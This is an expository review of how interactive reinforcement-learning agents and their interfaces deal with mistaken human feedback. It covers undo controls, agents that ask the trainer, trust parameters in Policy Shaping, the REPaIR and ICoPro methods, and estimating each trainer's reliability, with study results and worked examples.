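The test with people was small. The paper reports two users but describes learning curves for four. They used about 300 scores to teach a simulated robot arm to press a button. The paper doesn't report how often they revised a score, and it has no comparison group that couldn't make revisions, so it provides no direct evidence that revision helped.

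No controlled study appears to have had people train the same agent with and without a way to retract feedback, or to have changed only the numbers assigned to the same signals. Shi argues that researchers often treat the interface as an implementation detail. Shi's comparison of six interfaces lists no undo control for any of them, but the summary is short and could easily have left one out. One of the six, which lets people compare groups of robot behaviours, uses colour to show the choices they have already made.

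*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), a configurable interface for studying human feedback, could support such experiments. Researchers can set its rating slider to two values or a finer scale, and the interface can record everything the user does. Metz and colleagues point out that models of feedback quality often rest on simplified assumptions and that research on the human side has been limited.

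### When "undo" reverses the agent's action

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal explain the idea behind Sophie's UNDO in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*. Praise means the agent did something right, but criticism can also be about what it should do next. If the trainer criticises Sophie for turning towards the wrong side of the kitchen, the trainer probably wants her to turn back and to avoid that turn in future.

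The modified Sophie reverses an action only if the reward was below −0.25, so criticism of −0.2 would lower the action's value without making her go back. She can't reverse the use of one object on another, such as tipping eggs into the bowl. When she has nothing to reverse, she picks her next action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely.

Thomaz and Breazeal tested this online with 97 non-experts. Each person trained either the ordinary Sophie or a version with UNDO until they thought she could bake the cake alone.

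| Average during training | Ordinary Sophie | Sophie with UNDO | Reduction | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6.94 | 4.37 | 37% | < 0.001 |
| Failures before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 | 40% | < 0.001 |
| Actions before the first success | 208.9 | 164.9 | 21% | 0.01 |
| Total actions | 255.7 | 224.2 | 12% | 0.095 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 | 13% | 0.01 |

The reduction in failures is the clearest result. Sophie took fewer actions with UNDO, but she also failed less often per action. The averages imply about 1.9 failures per 100 actions with UNDO and 2.7 without it. A likely reason is that she left dangerous situations sooner. If the trainer criticises her for turning to the oven with the eggs in her hand, the modified Sophie turns away immediately, while the ordinary Sophie may put the eggs in the oven on her next move.

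People may also have trained her differently because they could see her respond to criticism. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the direct effect of going back. It also didn't measure what happened after mistaken signals, when UNDO can make things worse.

Suppose all of Sophie's action values are 0 and her learning rule uses a step size of 0.3, and ignore the small environment reward. She picks up the spoon, which she needs, but the trainer accidentally sends −1. The value of picking up the spoon falls to −0.3, and she puts it down. If the trainer now sends +1 to make up for the mistake, Sophie learns that putting the spoon down was right.

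A second −1 would work better, because Sophie would again undo her last action, this time by picking up the spoon. If the trainer then sent +1, the value of picking it up would rise from −0.3 to 0.09, whereas correct praise the first time would have given it a value of 0.3. Sophie would also have learned to avoid putting the spoon down in that situation. Action reversal lets the trainer restore the kitchen's state, but it doesn't remove the mistaken signal's effect on what Sophie has learned.

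Thomaz and Breazeal used criticism differently with Leonardo, a robot that learned tasks through conversation. After demonstrating a task, Leonardo leaned forward and waited for the teacher's feedback. If the teacher said "no", it stayed where it was, waited for the teacher to guide it through the rest of the task, and then stored the completed sequence as a new example. A mistaken "no" wouldn't make Leonardo undo correct work, and the teacher might notice the mistake when the robot waited for more instructions.

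### When the agent asks first

Another way to use action reversal is to have the agent ask whether its last action was good. Stahlhut, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction in reinforcement learning reduces the need for finely tuned hyperparameters*, tested this on simulated arms with one, two or three joints. After each move, the agent had a fixed probability, L, of asking a teacher to judge the move. If the teacher said it was bad, the agent undid it and tried another.

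The teacher was a program that accepted any move that didn't take the hand further from the goal. The researchers tried 22 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of exploration, and repeated each one ten times. Asking gave the one-joint arm no clear advantage. With two or three joints, the learner that asked was faster under every combination, but only barely when the settings suited the task.

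The two-joint arm learned faster even when it asked after only 10% of its moves, and asking after 30% gave most of the benefit. The three-joint arm needed to ask more often. Stahlhut and colleagues varied the asking rate, L, only for the settings where asking had made the largest difference, so these results probably overstate the usual benefit.

The simulated teacher was sometimes wrong. Because the joints have a limited range, the arm may have to swing away from the goal before reaching it. The teacher rejected every such move, so a learner that always asked the teacher would undo them all and get stuck. Stahlhut and colleagues therefore kept L at 99% or below.

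If the teacher rejects every available move, the learner can move on only when it happens not to ask. This takes an average of 1/(1 − L) attempts, where L is the probability that it asks. The average is 100 attempts if L is 99%, 10 if it is 90% and about 1.4 if it is 30%, so a learner that asks less often can escape a teacher's consistent errors much sooner.

Random errors are less serious. The error rate estimated earlier from Yu and colleagues' repeated clips was 14%. If a teacher wrongly rejects good moves at that rate, a learner that asks the teacher 30% of the time undoes about 4% of its good moves, and one that asks 99% of the time undoes about 14%.

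This learner also differs from Sophie by updating its estimates only after moves that it hasn't undone. If the teacher rejects a good move by mistake, the learner loses time and a chance to learn from it, but unlike Sophie it doesn't record the move as bad. A designer who expects many wrong presses could use the same approach as Stahlhut and colleagues, although the agent would then learn nothing from justified criticism either and might repeat the bad move.

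Some actions can't be undone. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), people taught a robot arm to handle objects. They could take over the controls to correct it or mark its behaviour as bad. If it pushed an object off the table, marking this as bad helped keep the data that followed out of training. All the participants said that being able to mark behaviour as bad helped when they couldn't correct the robot. The method ignores behaviour marked as bad, so a mistaken mark wastes good data but doesn't teach the robot to do the opposite.

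### Can trainers tell that their feedback did harm?

A trainer who has misunderstood the task has no reason to use an undo button until the agent starts to behave badly, and even then the problem may not be obvious. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people could tell if their feedback had improved an agent.

One study analysed data from 280 online participants. The agent moved around a grid with coloured balls, lava and an exit. A blue ball was worth 4 points and a green one 2. The agent lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, people watched the agent and indicated what it should have done whenever they disagreed with an action. This kind of feedback is more informative than evaluative feedback, but people still had to judge whether their feedback had worked.

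After each round, the system compared policies that the researchers had trained in advance and picked the one that agreed most with the person's corrections, without retraining the agent. In a control group of 69 people, the agent switched to the new policy automatically. The new policy did better than the old one in 74% of updates on the board where people had given their corrections, but in only 65% of updates when the researchers averaged the scores over 18 boards.

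Everyone else saw the old and new policies side by side and could reject the new one. Of these people, 62 saw the policies on the board they had just corrected, 76 on a random board, and 73 on a board chosen to maximize the difference in score.

When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw it on the board they had corrected made the right choice 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% when the board was chosen for its large difference (p = 0.0002). The researchers had warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse, but the warning alone didn't overcome people's tendency to accept them.

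Using the same board did help people judge the agent's performance on that board. When an update was an improvement, people who saw the same board made the right choice on it 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the board with the largest difference (p = 0.004). They also rated the demonstration higher for showing the effect of their feedback. A demonstration can therefore seem informative yet mislead people about how the agent will behave elsewhere.

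The people who saw the largest differences trained the best agents, whose final policies scored an average of 9.77 points over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 for people who saw random boards and 8.11 for the control group. The control group's lower score reflects both not seeing a demonstration and being unable to reject updates.

This method would be hard to use in a real training session, because the system used the task's true scoring rule to find the most informative board. A system that depends on human feedback usually has no such rule. It could instead look for situations where the old and new policies act differently, but some of those differences might not matter to the trainer.

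Rejecting an update is also less precise than retracting a signal. The agent goes back to its old policy, so the trainer loses the effects of any good corrections from that round as well as the bad ones. The corrections remain in the record and can influence the system's next choice of policy. To remove a mistaken correction, the trainer would have to find it among all the others, and comparing the two policies doesn't show which correction caused the problem.

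## Can the agent discount mistaken feedback by itself?

An algorithm can also limit the damage from mistaken feedback without the trainer's help. It can discount every signal a little, or look for signals that seem wrong because they conflict with environment reward or other feedback.

### One number for trust

Policy Shaping treats all labels as equally reliable. Its consistency parameter, C, is the assumed share of labels that are correct, and each "right" label multiplies the odds that an action is right by C/(1 − C). This factor is 1.5 when C is 0.6 and 9 when C is 0.9. The table shows the effect of the same three labels at each value of C, starting from even odds unless stated.

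| Labels for an action | Chance it is right if C = 0.6 | If C = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Three "right" | 77% | 99.9% |
| Two "right" and one "wrong" | 60% | 90% |
| Three "right", but environment reward favours the only other action by 4 to 1 | 46% | 99.5% |

If the three labels in the last row are mistakes, an agent that assumes 0.9 will follow them almost every time, but an agent that assumes 0.6 will still slightly prefer the other action.

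Low trust makes learning slower. If 40% of labels are wrong at random, C is 0.6, and the formula passes 95% only when "right" labels outnumber "wrong" ones by eight. At that error rate, a trainer takes about 40 labels on average to build that lead.

In 2013, Griffith and colleagues tested Advise, their Policy Shaping algorithm, on small versions of two video games. Pac-Man had to eat two pellets on a 5-by-5 grid without meeting a ghost. In Frogger, a frog had to cross a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The reward was +500 points for winning, −500 for losing and −1 for each step. A person marked the right action in every state beforehand, and a simulated trainer gave labels based on those answers, with a set error rate.

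The researchers compared Advise with three of the TAMER+RL methods, which turn each label into a number. They ran each method 500 times, with 300 episodes per run. In the table, the first figure is for Pac-Man and the second for Frogger. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as the same learner without feedback, and a negative score means it did worse. The paper's own table appears to swap the settings of two cases, so the descriptions here follow the paper's text.

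| Simulated feedback | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, always correct | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| On 10% of actions, always correct | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| On half of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.05 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| On every action, 55% correct | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −0.47 / 0.00 | −2.87 / −0.32 |

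Labels that are 55% correct contain almost no information. Advise gave them almost no weight and did about as well as the learner without feedback, while the other three methods clearly did worse with them in Pac-Man. But when 80% of the labels were correct, action biasing and reward shaping both beat Advise in Pac-Man.

The comparison favoured Advise because the researchers gave it the true error rate, while the other methods kept settings chosen for perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues partly addressed this by trying action biasing with larger rewards. In Pac-Man, making each label worth 1,000 points helped when 80% of labels were correct. When only 55% were correct, the same value made the agent perform far worse than the learner without feedback, and the best value was 0. A designer who turns labels into numbers therefore has to use smaller numbers for a less reliable trainer. With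 reward shaping in Frogger, any value above 1 could trap the agent in an endless loop when feedback was rare or inconsistent.

The settings of the other three methods also depended on the size of the task. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, Advise still learned faster than the learner without feedback, while the other methods made hardly any difference. They would have needed new settings for how strongly feedback counted and how quickly its influence faded, whereas Advise's setting, C, depends only on the trainer.

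### What happens when C is wrong

The designer rarely knows C. In another test, the trainer labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, and the researchers set C to 0.55, 0.8 or 1. With C at 0.55, Advise learned only slightly faster than without feedback. With C at 1, it learned faster than with the correct value of 0.8.

Overconfidence probably helped because errors were random and the agent often collected several labels for the same action. If each label is right 80% of the time, an agent that always follows the majority of five labels is right 94% of the time. With a single label, it would be wrong 20% of the time, and it might then avoid a right action and never collect the labels that would correct the mistake. Griffith and colleagues therefore warned that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy when feedback is rare. They recommended overestimating C by as little as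 possible, and left estimating it during training to later work.

Even a correct C gives only the trainer's average accuracy. Suppose Sophie's trainer is always right about the bowl and always wrong about the oven, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Policy Shaping will learn too slowly at the bowl, and every label at the oven will make it more confident in the wrong action.

### Checking feedback against the final score

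In 2020, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, proposed a filter that estimates trust separately for each action in each state. They called it REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources). It works as follows:

1. During an episode, the system records every state, action and feedback signal, and adds up the environment reward.
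2. At the end, it compares the total with the best total from any earlier episode that included the same action in the same state, and keeps the higher one.
3. It rescales these best totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The result is the trust in praise for that action. Trust in criticism is 1 minus that number.
4. If trust in a signal is at or above an upper threshold, the system keeps the signal. If trust is at or below a lower threshold, it reverses the signal. In between, it discards the signal.

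REPaIR uses the best total rather than the average because an untrained agent can take a correct action and still ruin the episode much later. One good episode shows at least that success is possible after that action.

In the simulated test, the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. Ending it correctly earned 100 points, ending it wrongly lost 10, and every other action lost 1. A perfect episode therefore earned 94. The next table applies the rule to three actions, assuming that the best totals so far range from −20 to 94.

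| Action | Best total | Trust in "good" | Trust in "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing one of the six objects correctly | 94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Placing a seventh object, later removed | 92 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Ending the task with eight objects in the first bin | −18 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With Policy Shaping, the researchers set the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.35. The rule is good at identifying disastrous actions but poor at identifying those that only waste effort. If a trainer praises the agent for ending the task with eight objects in the first bin, REPaIR correctly turns the praise into criticism. Placing a seventh object is also a mistake, but because the agent can still finish with 92 points afterward, REPaIR would turn a trainer's correct criticism of that action into praise.

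The trainer in this test was a program that gave correct feedback in some states, chosen at random, and wrong feedback in the rest. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0% to 100%. They added REPaIR to Policy Shaping, action biasing and control sharing, with each method's trust setting fixed at 0.8. They compared each combination with ten versions of the same method without REPaIR, each with a different trust setting. The table shows how many of the ten versions did significantly worse than the combination with REPaIR, followed by how many did significantly better.

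| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

According to the paper, REPaIR matched or improved performance at 83% of feedback levels for control sharing and action biasing, and at all levels for Policy Shaping. The largest gains came when most states received wrong feedback. When at least 60% of states received correct feedback, REPaIR beat only 10 of the 60 versions of control sharing and action biasing and lost to 26. The reversal of correct criticism may be one reason. REPaIR still offers some protection to a designer who doesn't know the error rate and could easily choose one of the bad trust settings. But it adds two thresholds, which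 the researchers set separately for each method.

REPaIR was also tested on a real robot arm learning to find and grasp a cup. A camera system gave positive feedback for movements towards the cup. In a quarter of positions, the gripper hid the cup completely, and the system gave negative feedback by mistake. Over five runs, the arm's average score was 1,788 with REPaIR, compared with 1,680 for Policy Shaping with C at 0.8 and 1,027 with C at 0.2. The differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.44). Neither test used feedback from people.

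*Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) again addressed trainers who are wrong about particular actions, as well as those who pay attention only some of the time. In *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2023) used forecasts of how an agent's reward will rise during training. In principle, a forecast could reveal bad feedback earlier than REPaIR does, because REPaIR has little evidence about an action until the agent has scored well in an episode that included it.

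### When the programmed reward is wrong too

REPaIR assumes that the environment reward is correct. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues defend this assumption by citing a proof that an agent with an unreliable reward signal and no other information can't work out what people want.

However, many programmed rewards are only approximately right. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combines such a reward, called a proxy, with human corrections that may also be wrong. A person watches a short clip of the agent and can correct it by picking a moment and showing what the agent should have done.

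Their algorithm, ICoPro, repeats three phases. The agent first acts and collects corrections. It then adjusts its action values until its preferred action matches 98% of the corrections. In the third phase, it learns from the proxy reward while a penalty holds it close to the corrections. The penalty for each correction is

max [ Q(s,a) + margin ] − Q(s,a*)

Here a* is the action the person chose. The maximum runs over all actions, and the margin is 0 for a* and 0.05 for every other action. Suppose the person says the car should have changed lane, which the agent values at 0.50, while it values braking at 0.60. The penalty is (0.60 + 0.05) − 0.50 = 0.15, and it falls to 0 once the value of changing lane is 0.05 higher than that of any other action. If changing lane keeps leading to crashes, the proxy reward lowers its value again. ICoPro doesn't identify which corrections were mistakes, so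 the learned values are a compromise between the person's corrections and the proxy reward.

Simulated labellers provided most of the evidence. In the Atari game Boxing, an agent trained with the proxy reward alone scored 2 and one trained with corrections alone scored 25. ICoPro, which combines the two, scored 62, close to the labeller's own 66. The combination didn't always help. In Hero, with the smaller of two sets of corrections, ICoPro scored about 17,900, compared with 19,400 for the proxy reward alone.

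Jiang and colleagues then replaced some of the corrections with random actions. Performance held up well when they replaced up to about a quarter, and ICoPro could still do significantly better than the labeller when they replaced half. They also tested weaker labellers, which made systematic errors about when and how to correct the agent. ICoPro usually worked with these too, but adding corrections from a weak labeller tended to make the agent worse, while adding corrections with random errors mainly made the results less variable. This fits the idea that random mistakes average out and systematic ones accumulate.

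In the user study, people gave 500 corrections for the game Pong and for a simulated motorway. On the motorway, the proxy reward was −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the instructions were to make the car drive fast and overtake without crashing. The table compares ICoPro with an agent that only imitated the corrections.

| Measure | ICoPro | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pong score (from −21 to 21) | 7.8 | −11.3 |
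| Average speed on the motorway (maximum 30) | 29.0 | 27.9 |
| Motorway episodes with a crash | 22% | 41% |

The proxy reward clearly helped, but the study can't show how much of the improvement came from overcoming people's mistakes, because 500 corrections may be too few to learn from by imitation even if every one is right. The car also crashed in 22% of episodes, which isn't good driving by the instructions people received.

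The motorway example also shows how a filter could reverse correct feedback. Suppose a trainer with two buttons criticises the car for driving too slowly, and REPaIR checks the criticism against the crash penalty. Some slow drives end without a crash, so their total is 0, the highest possible. Trust in the criticism is therefore 0, and REPaIR turns it into praise for driving slowly, even though the trainer's feedback was the only source of information about speed.

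ICoPro would keep the correction, because a crash penalty does not favour slow driving. But if the programmed reward had favoured slow driving, ICoPro would also have weakened the trainer's correct feedback. A designer can change the relative weights of the reward and the corrections, but has to know which is more likely to be wrong.

### Looking for signals that disagree

Without a programmed reward, a system can look for disagreement within the feedback itself. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a group of trainers, some of whom may be deliberately misleading. Its method asks the group to label the actions it is most uncertain about, weights each person's labels by that person's estimated reliability, and combines the result with what the agent has learned from environment reward. Estimating each person's reliability improves on Policy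 Shaping's single preset C, and choosing uncertain actions uses people's time on the labels that should be most informative.

It may seem impossible to measure reliability without knowing the right answers, but agreement between people can be enough. Suppose trainers 1 and 2 are right with probabilities c₁ and c₂ and make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

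2 × agreement − 1 = (2c₁ − 1)(2c₂ − 1)

Three trainers give three such equations for three unknowns. If trainers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of actions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, the products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For trainer 1, (2c₁ − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.9 if most trainers do better than chance. By the same method, c₂ is 0.8 and c₃ is 0.6. In the Policy Shaping formula, one label from trainer 1 therefore outweighs five labels from trainer 3.

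The method's weakness is that it assumes trainers make errors independently. If trainers 1 and 2 both believe that Sophie should put the empty tray in the oven, they will agree with each other and disagree with a third trainer who knows the recipe. The calculation will then overestimate their reliability and underestimate the third trainer's. A product with only one trainer can't use this method.

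With a single trainer, a system can learn how that person's feedback varies. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, assumed that people often praise actions that are nearly right. Their algorithm, ABLUF, models the chance of praise as

μ × exp( −d² / 2σ² )

where d is the action's distance from the one the trainer prefers, μ is the chance of praise for the preferred action, and σ is how tolerant the trainer is. If μ is 0.9 and σ is 1, the trainer praises an action one step away 55% of the time and an action two steps away 12% of the time. ABLUF estimates σ and the preferred action together as training continues, so praise for a near miss no longer counts as a contradiction.

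In a study by He and colleagues, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. ABLUF finished in fewer steps than Loftin and colleagues' I-SABL and another algorithm that used values of +1, 0 and −1, and it came closer to the best behaviour (p < 0.01). It also did better than both with simulated trainers whose habits were random, except that the best action in every state had the highest chance of praise and the lowest chance of criticism. A trainer who always prefers the wrong action breaks that restriction, and ABLUF would confidently learn the wrong preference.

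### Asking the trainer to confirm

A system could instead ask the trainer about doubtful signals. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that an action is right, and the trainer knows the right answer but presses the wrong button 14% of the time, as estimated earlier. Out of 100 signals for such actions, about 21 will be "bad", and nearly 13 of those will be slips, compared with only one or two of the 79 "good" signals. If the system asked about the 21 "bad" signals, it could catch about nine tenths of all slips.

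Discarding the 21 surprising signals would remove the same slips, but would also lose more than eight correct criticisms. Those criticisms are the most useful signals because they contradict the agent's wrong estimates. Asking the trainer to confirm surprising signals keeps them, but works less well early in training, when the agent is equally uncertain about everything and each signal has the same 14% chance of being a slip. A question also interrupts the trainer, who may have forgotten the action by then or may press the wrong button again.

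The second study by He and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about asking people whether they meant their feedback. In it, 40 students taught a system how bright they wanted a lamp to be while reading, watching videos and talking. Choosing a level directly took an average of 7.9 steps per situation, compared with 6.0 when giving feedback to ABLUF. People who found the light too bright tended to pick a very dark level and then gradually brighten it. But choosing one of ten levels is harder than answering whether a press was intentional, so the result doesn't show that confirmation would be slow.

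A trainer who is confident but wrong will confirm the mistake. Confirmation is more useful when the trainer is right and the programmed reward is wrong. In the motorway example, the system could show the trainer the criticism of slow driving before reversing it. A trainer who wanted the car to go faster would confirm the criticism, and the designer would discover that the reward had left out speed.
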